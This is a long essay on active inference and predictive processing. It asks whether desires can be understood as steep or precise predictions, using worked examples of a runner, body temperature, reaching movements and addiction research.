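Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, identify another weakness of Jeffrey's rule as a way to choose actions. The rule amounts to picking a goal at random according to how desirable it is, then inferring an action from that goal, regardless of whether the goal is achievable. Suppose the runner can enter either a national race, with a 1% chance of winning, or a local one, with a 60% chance. Her desired distribution assigns probability 0.9 to winning the national race and 0.1 to winning the local one. If she starts out equally likely to enter either,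 then under Jeffrey's rule she enters the national race with probability 0.9.

Gottwald and Braun describe an alternative from machine learning. The agent adds a variable for success, which is more likely when the outcome is more desirable, and infers which action it would probably have taken if it had succeeded. To do this, the runner multiplies the desirability of each win by its probability, which gives 0.9 × 0.01 for the national race and 0.1 × 0.6 for the local one. She now enters the national race with probability 0.13. Once she has chosen, she can also drop the assumption of success and return to her ordinary forecast of the result.

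### Drives and anchors

The essay proposes leaving the probability of a goal unset and letting forces called *drives* pull it upwards, while evidence acts as an *anchor* that holds other beliefs in place. The agent's beliefs settle where drives and anchors balance. In the race, evidence about running anchors the runner's beliefs about what training achieves, but not her belief that she will train, because that belief would fulfil itself whatever its value. Pulling up "I will win" should therefore mostly raise "I will train", possibly to certainty.

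The essay contains no equations for these forces, but a simple model shows how they could work. Suppose evidence holds each belief about training in place like a spring. The drive pulls on "I win if I train" in proportion to how likely she is to train, and on "I win if I don't" in proportion to how likely she isn't. Each belief moves by the pull divided by its spring's stiffness. No spring holds the probability of training, so once these beliefs settle, it drifts towards whichever option looks better. The outcome depends on how strong the drive is relative to the stiffness of the springs.

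| Drive divided by stiffness | Probability that she trains | Her estimate of winning | Her actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

In this model, a stronger drive to win can make her less likely to train. A weak drive makes her certain to train and hardly affects her other beliefs, but the drive in the last row is so strong that she stays at home. She initially thought she probably wouldn't train, so the drive mostly raised her estimated chance of winning without training. That rose from 0.04 to 0.64, overtaking her estimated chance of winning with training, which rose only to 0.56.

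The author therefore defines a fully rational agent as the limiting case in which drives are arbitrarily small compared with anchors. The idea comes from the researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who called it "nilpotent preferences". In algebra, a nilpotent quantity becomes zero when multiplied by itself enough times. As the author recalls, Davidad first described a preference distribution that moves ever closer to the agent's beliefs, and later suggested replacing it with only a direction of push at each point. A target just above the runner's current estimate would lead her from 0.12 up to 0.36 and stop when she could do no more, whereas she would never reach a fixed target of 0.5.

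Richardson's *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (2026) proves something similar for a related model, in which an agent acts to reduce conflict among its beliefs. One part of the agent, called Faith, disbelieves bad outcomes, and worse outcomes create more conflict. If the agent's beliefs about the world are infinitely firm and Faith has only finite strength, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. If Faith is infinitely strong and the beliefs are not, it chooses the action that could lead to the best outcome, however unlikely. Suppose the woman who wanted milk thinks there is only a 20% chance of finding some in the fridge. She goes to the shop in the first case and to the fridge in the second, because the best outcome at the fridge is worth 10, compared with 6 at the shop.

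Richardson observes that an agent can remove such a conflict by acting differently, by changing its preferences so that it is content with its situation, or by changing its beliefs about the world, which is wishful thinking. Wishful thinking is likely to create more conflict later, so he concludes that an agent has good reason to restrict which of its own states it may alter. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection to mixing planning with prediction, but it does so by preventing the goal from changing some beliefs.

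The repair has a weakness when an agent also has evidence about its own behaviour. If the runner has given up training every year for a decade, that record is evidence against "I will train" as strong as any evidence she has about running, and an arbitrarily small drive couldn't overcome it. Her drive has to be weak compared with her evidence about what training achieves, yet strong compared with her evidence about herself. She could meet both conditions by recognising that her past doesn't constrain her as physiology does. But she would then need to know which facts are up to her, and Demski doubted that agents could always learn this.

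### Preferring to believe something

People's drives don't seem to be vanishingly small. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, model an agent that has preferences about its own beliefs. They extend the preference distribution C to cover what the agent believes. In their model the agent chooses the belief that maximises

how pleasant the belief is + α × how well it fits the evidence − λ × how far it is from the prior

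The last distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, λ is the penalty for changing one's mind, and α is the weight the agent gives to accuracy. If every belief is equally pleasant and both α and λ are 1, the agent follows Bayes's rule.

The effect of a preference is easiest to see in log-odds. If there are two possible states and the agent would like to be certain of the first, solving for the best belief gives

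new log-odds = prior log-odds + (α/λ) × log-likelihood ratio + 1/λ

The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours the first state, and the last term is pure wishful thinking. Suppose the runner wants to believe she will win, and λ is 1. Without training or news, her estimate rises from 0.12 to 0.27. A rival with the same information who wants to believe she will lose lowers his estimate from 0.12 to 0.05. If λ is 10, the two estimates are 0.13 and 0.11, because a higher λ penalises moves away from the starting estimate more heavily.

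Hyland and Albarracin simulated pairs of agents like this, giving both the same prior and the same evidence. The agents ended up with clearly different beliefs when λ and α were low. When α was high, strong evidence made their beliefs converge again, though not necessarily on the conclusion that Bayes's rule would give. In another simulation, an agent chose which of two pieces of evidence to look at. It chose the one that supported the belief it liked when the penalty for changing its mind was small, but when the penalty was large, it could prefer unwelcome evidence that required only a small revision.

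The simulations reproduce patterns found in people, but Hyland and Albarracin haven't yet fitted the model to human data. They argue that these biases can be adaptive, since changing one's mind takes effort and people may lose friends over it. But the benefit may be partly imaginary. They cite research in which American partisans expected their own side to react to dissent with much more anger than it did.

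In this model, a drive pulls a probability upward, and the danger for belief webs is that self-deception can raise it as well as training. Only the anchors favour training over self-deception, so wishful thinking should be strongest where evidence is weak. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) reports a consistent experimental result from 2024, in which wishful thinking was stronger when the evidence was more ambiguous. But it appeared only when people faced losses, not when they stood to gain, which a simple upward pull doesn't explain.

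### Believing in something

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, distinguishes predicting something from *believing in* it, two attitudes that the essay's author combines. At an early workshop, she asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". She first thought they had misunderstood what a belief was. By 2024 she had concluded that *believing in* something is a different and equally useful attitude.

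In her account, an ordinary belief is like a bet on something the belief doesn't affect. Believing in something is more like pledging money to a project that will go ahead only if enough people contribute. A person who believes in something commits some time or effort to it, expecting that this will be worthwhile. So it makes sense to prefer believing in good things, whereas a forecast of snow shouldn't depend on whether one likes snow.

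Salamon applies this to writing a difficult email. She may "believe in" finishing within three hours, which is how long it would take if nothing went wrong, while predicting that it will probably take longer. She uses the target to decide how long to spend looking for each word. If she used her realistic forecast instead, she might spend too long on an unimportant sentence. She says she learned to keep the target and the forecast separate partly by playing difficult games for about 20 hours, fully trying to win while knowing that she probably wouldn't.

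She also has a test for telling this attitude from deception. A company director who inflates the firm's prospects will lose support if investors see how the director got the figures, whereas one who sets out a plan worth backing and commits to it can reveal the reasoning and keep their support.

If Salamon is right, the runner can train as though she is going to win and still bet on herself as if her chance were exactly 0.36. In the essay's theory, she would accept slightly worse odds unless her drive is negligible, because she has only one estimate and the drive has raised it. Hyland suggested in a comment on Salamon's post that "believing in" could be a separate preference distribution, like C.

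### Getting stuck

Even if drives barely affect beliefs about the world, they may lead to a poor choice among self-fulfilling beliefs. *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives the example of self-confidence. Someone who thinks they are competent expects to improve, so they make the effort and become more competent, while someone who thinks they are incompetent sees no point in trying and gets worse.

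The runner could get stuck in the same way. Suppose training helps only if she keeps it up all month, and a month's training feels as bad to her as losing a 10% chance of winning. Starting today is worth the effort only if 0.32 times her chance of keeping it up is more than 0.1, which requires a chance above 31%. If she puts it at 50%, her drives pull her towards starting, and each session makes her more confident. At 25%, they pull her towards staying in, and each missed session confirms her doubts. She stays stuck because no small increase from 25% looks worthwhile, even though training for the whole month would be worth 0.26 to her and not training is worth only 0.04.

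*FixDT* avoids this trap in principle, because it compares the two fixed points directly and picks the better one. The essay's author acknowledges that belief webs have no such mechanism and may settle in a poor equilibrium. The author tentatively suggests that the agent could explore a hypothetical without interference from its current beliefs. The runner would imagine herself as someone who always finishes what she starts, work out what would follow, and gradually shift some probability towards that life. This seems psychologically realistic, but the agent must then reason from premises it thinks are false and recognise that the result is better. Recognising this looks very much like evaluating an outcome with a utility function.

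### Where drives come from

Most human goals, such as finishing a dissertation, are too recent for evolution to have provided a drive for each one. The essay's author guesses that evolution built in only a few drives, which act on simple beliefs such as "I will feel pleasure tomorrow" or "I won't be stressed this evening". Their effects then spread through the web of beliefs. "I'll finish my dissertation soon" is a goal because the drives affect its probability, through what the student believes about how finishing would feel. Since drives affect every belief to some extent, except in the limit where they vanish, goals differ from other beliefs only in degree.

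This is an attractive account of how people acquire and lose goals. If the student comes to believe that a doctorate would make her miserable, finishing it stops being a goal, and no separate desire has to be removed. But the account doesn't explain the drives themselves. Nothing the student learns about the world determines that the force on "I will feel pleasure tomorrow" should point upwards. An agent with the same beliefs and evidence could have a drive that pulled that belief downwards.

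The author also suggests defining a fully rational agent's utility function from the choices it would make as its drives shrink towards zero. The drives must all shrink in proportion, so that if the pull towards pleasure starts out twice as strong as the pull towards calm, it stays twice as strong. Those proportions determine how the agent trades one off against the other, which is what utilities do in decision theory. They stay the same while the drives' influence on the agent's beliefs about the world disappears, so the agent ends up with accurate beliefs and a separate set of priorities.

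A drive is simpler than what people usually call a desire. It can't plan, and it depends on the web for the knowledge that training leads to winning or that a dissertation leads to relief. Still, it has an object and a direction, and it persists when the agent learns that the object is absent. By Michael Smith's test, that makes it a desire, and two people who agreed about every fact could still have different desires.

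## Whether strength can tell a desire from a belief

On the one-model view, shallow predictions are beliefs and steep ones are desires. We can therefore classify any prediction whose steepness we know, and check the result against cases where it is clear what a person believes and wants.

### Firm predictions that nobody wants

Almost everyone is certain that they will die. Someone who puts the chance at 99.9999% has log-odds of 13.8 for dying, twice the 6.9 they might have for eating supper tonight. No ordinary evidence would change their mind, yet they don't want to die, and they look both ways before crossing the road to avoid it.

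A defender could reply that dying at some unknown date implies nothing about what to do this afternoon. But an exam tomorrow does affect what to do today. Suppose a student is 99% sure that it will go badly. She may give up revising and so help to make the prediction true, much as Stampe's nervous tennis player served a double fault. If the exam then turns out to be easy, there is a large prediction error. If her prediction were a desire, she would remove the error by writing worse answers, but she is relieved and keeps writing.

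People also want things that they don't firmly predict. A gardener who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain may mildly wish for it, although her log-odds of −0.8 favour a dry day. A widower may long for his wife to come home while giving this no chance. If his strongest prediction showed what he wanted, he would want her to stay away. He may still lay two plates and listen for her key because some of his smaller predictions haven't caught up with her death. This may well be part of grief, but he can still long for her years after he stops laying the second plate.

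Habits pose a different problem for the criterion of strength, because they do lead to action. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that predictions often gain precision when a person repeats an action. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) explains habits and goal-directed behaviour in a single scheme that precision regulates. After 20 years, a nail-biter's prediction that her hand will go to her mouth could be among the strongest she has, and it regularly comes true. But she hates the habit and paints her nails with bitter varnish. The evidence has overridden her wish to stop every day for years, so by the criterion of strength that wish looks like a belief that she doesn't bite her nails, even though she knows she does.

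These cases rely on ordinary judgements about what people want, and a defender of a revisionary theory might reject those judgements. The mathematics of the one-model view raises a related problem that doesn't depend on them.

### The symmetry of the pull

In the earlier example of body temperature, an agent predicted 37 °C while its sensors read 35, and a steeper prediction led it to act harder. That calculation kept the sensory precision at 1. If both precisions can vary, the remaining error after the estimate has settled is the gap of 2 °C times the prior's share of the total precision. The pull on the world is this error times the sensory precision:

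pull = (prior precision × sensory precision) / (prior precision + sensory precision) × gap

The formula treats the two precisions alike, so swapping them leaves the pull unchanged.

| Prior precision | Sensory precision | Settled estimate (°C) | Pull on the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 36.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 9 | 35.2 | 1.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 36.8 | 18 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 36.98 | 0.2 |

The agent in the top row barely revises its prediction and thinks it is nearly warm enough, while the agent in the next row revises its prediction to fit the evidence and knows it is cold. By the criterion of strength, the first has a desire for warmth and the second has a mistaken belief about its temperature, now mostly corrected, but both work equally hard to get warm.

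The third row has the same ratio of precisions as the first, so the estimate is the same, but the pull is ten times as strong. In the last row, the senses are so unreliable that the agent estimates almost exactly 37 °C and hardly acts. As the sensory precision approaches zero, so does the pull, however steep the prediction is. Making the prediction steeper also adds less and less pull. With a sensory precision of 1, the pull can never exceed 2, so an agent with a prior precision of a million acts only about a tenth harder than one with a prior precision of 9.

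Junker and colleagues write that the relative precision of predictions and observations can determine the direction of fit. In this model, relative precision determines only how far the agent changes its mind. An agent with sharp senses changes its mind almost completely and still acts on the world. This helps the one-model view in one respect, because an agent can be moved to change its temperature without being badly wrong about it. But it also means that an agent can both give way to evidence and act on the world, while the criterion assumes that these are alternatives.

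The formula also applies beyond body temperature. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, derive a rule for action in which the sensory precision multiplies the difference between the signal and the estimate. In their version, the product sets how quickly the agent changes its effort, so effort builds up as long as an error remains. In a cold room, an agent that followed this rule would keep increasing its heating until it reached 37 °C, provided the prior stayed fixed and the heating didn't overshoot too much. Even with a shallow prediction, the agent would eventually reach 37 °C, and the prediction's steepness would affect only how the temperature approached that target.

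Baltieri and Buckley compare their agent with a standard engineering design, which they apply to a block that has to stop at a chosen point on a frictionless surface. One part of the design estimates the block's position and speed. Another sets how hard to push, using this estimate and separate costs for missing the target and for effort. The costs, which play the part of desires, can change without changing the weight the design gives its sensors. An outside force that Baltieri and Buckley added, and that the design didn't represent, pushed the block away from the target. Their active-inference agent, which combines estimation and control, had the advantage of coping with unknown forces. However, they trace this advantage to the way effort builds up, and an engineer could add that feature to a design with separate costs.

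The pull also depends on the size of the gap, which is independent of steepness. *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, a theory of fatigue and depression, includes a simulated body whose set point is a prior with mean 1 and precision 1. Before a predicted disturbance, the mean rises to 2. This widens the gap and triggers corrective action, even though the sensory input has not changed. An agent can therefore start to act because its prediction has changed, even if it holds the new prediction no more firmly than the old one.

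### Which predictions reach the muscles

Clark, in *Beyond desire?*, and Van de Cruys and colleagues defend the one-model view by appealing to steepness, but they also point out that only some predictions are positioned to produce movement. Someone who is certain of dying or of doing badly in an exam isn't moved towards either outcome, because no reflex turns those predictions into movements.

But a prediction's position is different from its steepness. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) provides code for a simple "Bayesian thermostat", an agent that can change its temperature by moving. The code sets a desired temperature of 4 and gives the agent's expectations the same variance as its senses, 0.1. The agent can act only after the first quarter of the simulation. Until then, the "desired" temperature can only bias the agent's estimate,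 as any prior would. Then it starts to work as a goal, although its steepness hasn't changed.

Engineers can also make an agent respond more strongly without changing its predictions. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) shows that, in a limiting case, an active-inference controller is equivalent to a standard controller that responds to an error and to its accumulated total. The strength of each response is a sensory precision multiplied by a separate constant for action. Doubling this constant doubles the robot's response without changing its model of the world.

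A connection to the muscles doesn't separate desires from beliefs anyway. The predictions that engage reflexes are about signals from muscle spindles, which most people have never heard of and don't want. The woman's desire for milk affects her arm only through a chain of other predictions, and so does her belief that there is milk in the fridge. If either stopped influencing the chain, she wouldn't open the fridge. The nail-biter's habit, on the other hand, is very well connected to the muscles. So this connection helps explain how movement starts, but not how wanting milk differs from expecting to find it.

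Van de Cruys and colleagues add that the balance between belief and goal depends on how confident the agent is that it can attain the expected state through its own actions. That accounts for the gardener, who wishes for rain but doesn't try to produce it, but not for the student, who could be completely confident of failing if she handed in a blank paper. People also pursue jobs they doubt they will get. This confidence seems to affect which desires a person acts on, rather than which of their predictions are desires.

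### How quickly a prediction changes

Another defence is to measure strength by how slowly a prediction changes. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe goals as varying in their "imperviousness to evidence". This can differ from steepness, though the two may sound alike.

A steep prediction can change more easily than a flat one. Suppose someone has tossed a coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads. Their log-odds for heads on the next toss are zero, so the prediction has no steepness. Yet if the next ten tosses all come up heads, their estimate of the coin's chance of heads rises only to about 50.5%. Now suppose someone else is 99.9% sure that their keys are in their bag, but looks inside and doesn't see them. If that is 10,000 times as likely when the keys are elsewhere as when they are inside and overlooked, the log-odds fall from 6.9 to −2.3, which leaves a 9% chance that the keys are there.

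Speed of revision doesn't separate beliefs from desires either. Most people believe that coins are fair more strongly than they want them to be, and a sudden desire for ice cream can pass in a minute. It is more promising to ask *what* makes a prediction change. Under Michael Smith's test, seeing that a glass is empty should change the belief that it is full but not the desire that it be full. A single number for how slowly a prediction changes can't express this difference in response to the same evidence.

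Van de Cruys and colleagues can give a better answer, because they hold that the agent's model includes expectations about when to act on an error and when to update. A person might expect hunger to lead to eating rather than to the conclusion that they are a hungry sort of person. The model still has only one kind of state, since an expectation about how to treat errors is also a prediction. But strength would no longer distinguish desires from beliefs. A prediction would be a desire because of its relations to other predictions, so one of two equally strong predictions could be a desire and the other a belief.

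### Signals, preferences and policies

In newer models, several quantities could count as the "strength" of an agent's desire. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) varied two of them separately. Their agent looked for food and water on a six-by-six grid, and could die of hunger, thirst or lack of oxygen. Drinking relieved its thirst but put it under water, where it lost oxygen. The first intervention gave the agent more reliable signals about its most urgent need and less reliable signals about the others. The second made food more desirable as the agent's estimate of its hunger rose, and water more desirable as its estimate of its thirst rose.

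On average, the agent survived for 56% of a 120-step episode with neither intervention, 83% with better signals, 67% with adjustable preferences, and 94% with both. The improvement from adjustable preferences alone was too uncertain to establish on these 11 grid layouts. In a further test on 72 layouts, both interventions helped on average, and each helped more when the agent also had the other.

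Better signals made the agent surer of its bodily state but had no clear effect on how close it came to dying. Stronger preferences kept its most endangered need further from the lethal limit. Because the signals were in fact more reliable, the experiment tested better information as well as the agent's trust in it. It still shows that knowing a prediction about thirst has become "stronger" isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. Grimbly and colleagues also distinguish a preference from a prior about a bodily state, which is a belief about the body. Giving the agent a steep prior that it isn't thirsty could make it ignore its thirst instead of looking for water.

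Defenders can also use the precision of policies, which Junker and colleagues equate with motivational force. It can look like strength of desire when the agent is only choosing how to get food. Suppose instead that the agent must choose between food and information. One policy provides food, which adds 0.5 to its score, where higher is better. The other provides no food but answers a yes-or-no question to which the agent gives even odds, which adds 0.69. At a policy precision of 1, the agent chooses food with probability 0.45.

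| Change | Probability of choosing food |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| Double the preference for food | 0.58 |
| Double the precision of policies | 0.40 |

Doubling the preference makes the agent more likely to choose food, but doubling the precision of policies makes it less likely to, because the agent follows its existing ranking more strictly and ranks finding out the answer above choosing food. So policy precision determines how decisively the agent acts on its priorities, but not what those priorities are.

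Van de Cruys and colleagues describe planning as firmly assuming that one will observe the desired outcomes, then inferring which policies would produce them. The same process would work for an unwanted outcome. If the student assumed just as firmly that she would fail, she could infer that she was going to hand in a blank paper. So the firmness of the assumption can't explain why agents plan to bring about some outcomes and not others. Kiverstein and colleagues and Krupnik appeal to feelings here, and the student's dread plausibly distinguishes her prediction from a goal. But then the agent has to register whether an outcome is good or bad for it, as well as how likely the outcome is.

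### The same kind of state in different places

The neural model in *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent* (Tekülve and Schöner, 2024) shows how beliefs and desires could be the same kind of state without differing in strength. The model is of a simulated robotic vehicle with an arm, in a world of paint buckets and coloured cubes. The robot learns what colour each paint produces on each cube, and it has a desire to paint a cube a particular colour.

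Schöner's *A DFT architecture for an intentional agent* models a robot's states as activity in populations of neurons. Neurons that stand for similar colours or places excite one another and inhibit the rest. When the input is strong enough, activity crosses a threshold and forms a peak, which can then withstand noise and competing inputs. The paint rules and the desired colour have separate representations, but both become active by crossing a threshold. The peak determines what a state is about, and the population's position in the architecture determines whether the state is a belief, a desire or something else.

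When the robot wants a purple cube, for example, the desired colour activates a belief about which paint and which cube would produce it, and this belief guides the search for both. If the robot doesn't remember a suitable cube, it explores. Once it has sprayed the cube and its camera detects purple, the match with the desired colour activates a separate group of neurons that represents success, which switches off the intention to paint.

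Tekülve and Schöner think this separate representation distinguishes the two directions of fit. A belief doesn't need one because it came about by matching the world, although other processes may later detect that it is wrong. A desire has to be active before the world matches it, and must stay active until the work is done. The belief in this example also stays active throughout the painting, but an activated belief ends when experience contradicts it, whereas a desire ends when experience fulfils it.

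This arrangement handles the earlier cases. The student's expectation of failure could be as stable as any desire, but it has no connections that would make her try to fail, or stop trying once she had failed. A faint wish could have the connections of a desire but only weak activity. The model is small, though, and Tekülve and Schöner call its treatment of desire trivial because the desired colour is given and never changes. The model shows that position can distinguish desires from beliefs in a working agent, but it isn't evidence that human brains are organised in the same way. This partly rescues the one-model view, since beliefs and desires could be made of the same material as long as the theory no longer uses steepness to tell them apart.

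### Ties between equal options

If steepness decides what an agent does, it isn't clear what the agent should do when two options are equally steep. Junker and colleagues use the example of Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands midway between two equally attractive bales of hay and must choose one or starve. People face similar choices between holidays or dishes on a menu. Junker and colleagues argue that an agent with only predictions cannot break such a tie. They cite the view that people break such ties by arbitrarily forming an intention, which is neither a belief nor a desire.

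Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole (2017), in *Attention in the predictive mind*, raise a similar problem about attention. In a 1975 experiment they discuss, Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen used half-silvered mirrors to overlay a film of a hand-clapping game on a film of a ball game. People could easily follow either film while ignoring the other, and could switch between them, but were bad at following both at once. Many predictive theorists identify attention with adjusting the precision of prediction errors. If the two films supply equally precise information, precision doesn't explain why someone who decides to watch the ball game sees the ball game.

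Clark (2017) replies in *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention* that voluntary attention comes from changing sets of beliefs, and that this objection is wrong to trace it to unanalysed desires. As Junker and colleagues explain the reply, the viewer predicts that they are already seeing the ball game. This raises the precision they expect from that film, and so they come to see it. Clark is willing to call this self-fulfilling prediction a desire to watch that film.

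Junker and colleagues answer that this denies that there are any real ties, because some hidden prediction always favours one side. They say the same to a reviewer who suggested that random noise in the brain could break the tie. Their answer to the reviewer seems too hasty. Two bales can be equally good and equally probable while chance makes one prediction slightly stronger, and a self-fulfilling prediction can turn that small difference into a decision. Tekülve and Schöner's robot does something like this when it has two objects in view. Inhibition between the competing locations allows only one peak to form, and in one of their simulations it forms over the left-hand object by chance. Decision theory doesn't break ties either, since two options with the same expected utility are equally good choices, so this isn't a special weakness of the one-model view.

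The more damaging part of their argument is about how we know which prediction was stronger. If the only evidence is that the person acted on it, nobody can act against their strongest desire. Clark's reply works well when an experimenter has just told someone to watch the ball game, because the instruction changes what that person expects to see before they look. Measuring precision in the brain before the choice would provide independent evidence in other cases too. But it wouldn't help with the nail-biter. If her strongest prediction was that her hand would go to her mouth, measuring it would let us predict that movement correctly, but we would still be wrong about what she wanted.

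## Whether one state can be belief and desire at once

Yon and colleagues raise a problem for the one-model view that would remain even if every strong prediction were a desire. A woman reaching for a cup has to know where her hand is. But on this view, she moves her hand by predicting that it is already on the cup. If she holds this prediction firmly enough to move her hand, it is hard to see how the same prediction could also track the fact that her hand is still in her lap.

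Suppose her hand is 30 cm from the cup and she predicts, with a precision of 1, that it is on the cup. If her sense of the arm's position has a precision of 9, then by Bayes's rule she estimates that the hand has moved 3 cm toward the cup. If the sensory precision is 1/9, she estimates that it has moved 27 cm. The hand hasn't moved, so the prediction error that is supposed to move her arm equals her mistake about where it is.

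Yon and colleagues call precision "zero-sum" because giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence. They conclude that a prediction can't work as a desire and as an evidence-sensitive belief at the same time. The arithmetic supports the weaker conclusion that a single estimate can't be accurate and also leave a large error. Even with sharp senses, the woman has an error of 3 cm, which could start the movement.

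### Damping sensation

Defenders of active inference accept this trade-off and propose that during movement the brain temporarily lowers the precision of the signals that the arm is at rest, which lets the prediction prevail. In *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, Brown, Adams and colleagues simulated an agent that can press with its finger. The agent has one sense that registers only the force it produces and another, representing touch, that also registers forces from outside.

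Brown and colleagues gave the agent a firm expectation that it was about to produce a brief push. With the damping parameter at 6, it pushed as expected. With the parameter at 2, the evidence of stillness outweighed the expectation, and the agent became confident that nothing was happening. They describe this as a failure to move, but their results over a range of settings show about half the maximum force at 2, where the expectation and the senses are equally precise. Movement therefore weakens gradually as the damping decreases, and the agent doesn't have to stop sensing altogether to act.

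In the simple cup example, damping helps only if it weakens the evidence going to the brain more than it weakens the reflex. In the earlier temperature example, where one sensory precision controlled both, lowering that precision made the agent act less.

People do feel their own actions less strongly. They find it almost impossible to tickle themselves. In force-matching experiments, people feel a force and then try to reproduce it. They press too hard when they press on themselves directly, but are more accurate when they press through a robot. Brown and colleagues explain this by assuming that people report the lowest force they are 90% confident of. Damping makes the agent less certain about its own push, so this lower limit falls and the agent presses harder to reach the same reported force. The simulated errors closely match the human ones.

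An older theory is that the brain predicts the sensations its commands will cause and cancels them. Brown and colleagues object that people also become less sensitive to touches that an experimenter applies during a movement, or up to 400 milliseconds before it. The brain couldn't have predicted these touches from its commands, so this is good evidence for a general damping of sensation. However, the experiments measure how intense a sensation feels, and Brown and colleagues say that attributes without an intensity, such as the pitch of a tone, can't show the effect. The position of a hand has no intensity either, so these results don't show whether people lose track of where their hands are.

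Another of their simulations bears on Yon and colleagues' argument because both the prediction and the evidence were precise. Brown and colleagues reduced the damping and raised the precision of the higher levels by four logarithmic units, or about 55 times. The agent could move again and perceived the forces accurately, but it always felt less force than it predicted, so it inferred that something outside was pushing back against its finger. Brown and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in schizophrenia. Patients match forces better than other people do, and some believe that others control their movements. In this model, an agent can act on a prediction while sensing clearly only if it invents a cause for the discrepancy.

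### Reaches corrected in flight

If damping kept the brain from sensing the hand during a movement, people should be bad at adjusting a reach once it had started. *Forward modeling allows feedback control for fast reaching movements* (Desmurget and Grafton, 2000) reviews experiments in which people reached for a target that jumped while their eyes were still turning towards it. People see poorly during such eye movements, so they didn't notice the jump. In one experiment, a target 20 degrees to the side jumped to 10 or 30 degrees.

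The hand set off towards the first position and curved smoothly towards the second. The correction was detectable about 110 milliseconds after the hand began to move, and it looked much the same whether or not people could see their hand. Reaches typically last 300 to 700 milliseconds, and a visual or bodily signal takes 80 to 100 milliseconds to affect a movement. If the brain relied only on the latest sensory signals, it would often be correcting for a position the hand had already left.

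Yon and colleagues treat corrections of this kind as evidence that people perceive their actions while performing them. The jumping target by itself is weak evidence for this, because it changed what people saw of the target, whereas damping is supposed to affect what they feel of the arm. A one-model agent could keep predicting that its hand was on the target, and the predicted position would move with the target. Desmurget and Grafton even describe a patient with no sense of her arm's position who corrected her reach without seeing her arm, though less accurately than other people.

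Other results they review show more clearly that the brain keeps track of the hand. In one study, people moved an unseen hand while a motor helped or resisted them, and then indicated where they thought it was. Their errors fitted a model that combined motor and sensory signals, but not a model that used either alone. In another study, people could correct the direction of very fast movements, lasting less than 130 milliseconds, even when they saw their hand only during the first half of the movement.

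Desmurget and Grafton conclude that the brain has a *forward model*, which uses both kinds of signal to estimate where the hand is and where it will end up. The brain compares the predicted end position with the target's and adjusts the movement if they differ.

The best reply from predictive theories places the two jobs at different levels of the hierarchy. In Adams and colleagues' theory, the brain predicts the whole course of a movement, so the prediction that reaches the spinal cord needn't be far ahead of the arm. If the woman's hand covers 30 cm in half a second and the prediction is 50 milliseconds ahead, the average gap is 3 cm. A slower, higher level can represent the cup as the end point. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but deny that this could be true of every level.

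The reply also relies on the two predictions being about different times. "My hand is in my lap now" and "my hand will be on the cup in half a second" don't contradict each other, so one model can contain both. But if Desmurget and Grafton are right, the brain also represents two positions for the *same* future moment. Suppose that, halfway through the reach, the forward model estimates that the hand will land 3 cm to the left of the cup. An agent that only forecasts should expect to miss. The woman changes the movement, because she compares the forecast with where she wants her hand to be. Both representations could be predictions made of the same neural material, but only the forecast changes when the evidence indicates a miss.

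An experiment with magnetic stimulation shows that these two functions can be separated. Desmurget, Grafton and their colleagues applied a single magnetic pulse over the left parietal cortex as people began to reach with the right hand. If the target then jumped, people pointed to its old position. Their reaches to a target that stayed still remained fairly accurate, and they could still correct reaches with the left hand after the same pulse. A defender of the hierarchy can say that the pulse stopped a higher level from revising its prediction while lower levels carried out the old one. This explanation still uses only predictions, but it assigns the two functions to different states.

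### Wanting a drug without expecting to enjoy it

People with an addiction can feel a strong urge to take a drug that they no longer expect to enjoy. In 1993 the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that repeated use makes part of the brain's dopamine system more sensitive in some people, which increases how much they want the drug but not how much they like it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence since then.

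The theory grew out of experiments on rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, they made the same licking movements as before. This surprised researchers, who had thought that dopamine produced pleasure and so expected the rats to stop enjoying sugar. In people, too, suppressing dopamine reduces wanting without reducing liking.

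In an experiment on people who used cocaine, one button delivered a dose of cocaine and another delivered salt water. One day the dose was so low that the participants couldn't feel it and the experimenters couldn't detect any effect on their heart and circulation. The participants reported that both buttons delivered only salt water and often insisted they were trying them equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. People who used opioids likewise worked for a very low dose of morphine they thought was a placebo, but not for an actual placebo.

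Yon and colleagues take such findings as evidence for separate belief-like and desire-like mechanisms. The findings do separate wanting a drug from expecting to enjoy it, but the basic one-model view doesn't equate the two. On that view, the addicted person predicts *taking* the drug, and someone can firmly predict this while also correctly predicting that it won't be pleasant. The cocaine experiment is harder to reconcile with the view because the participants' stated beliefs about their own behaviour were wrong. A defender has to say that an unconscious prediction caused the button presses, and needs evidence for that prediction other than the presses themselves.

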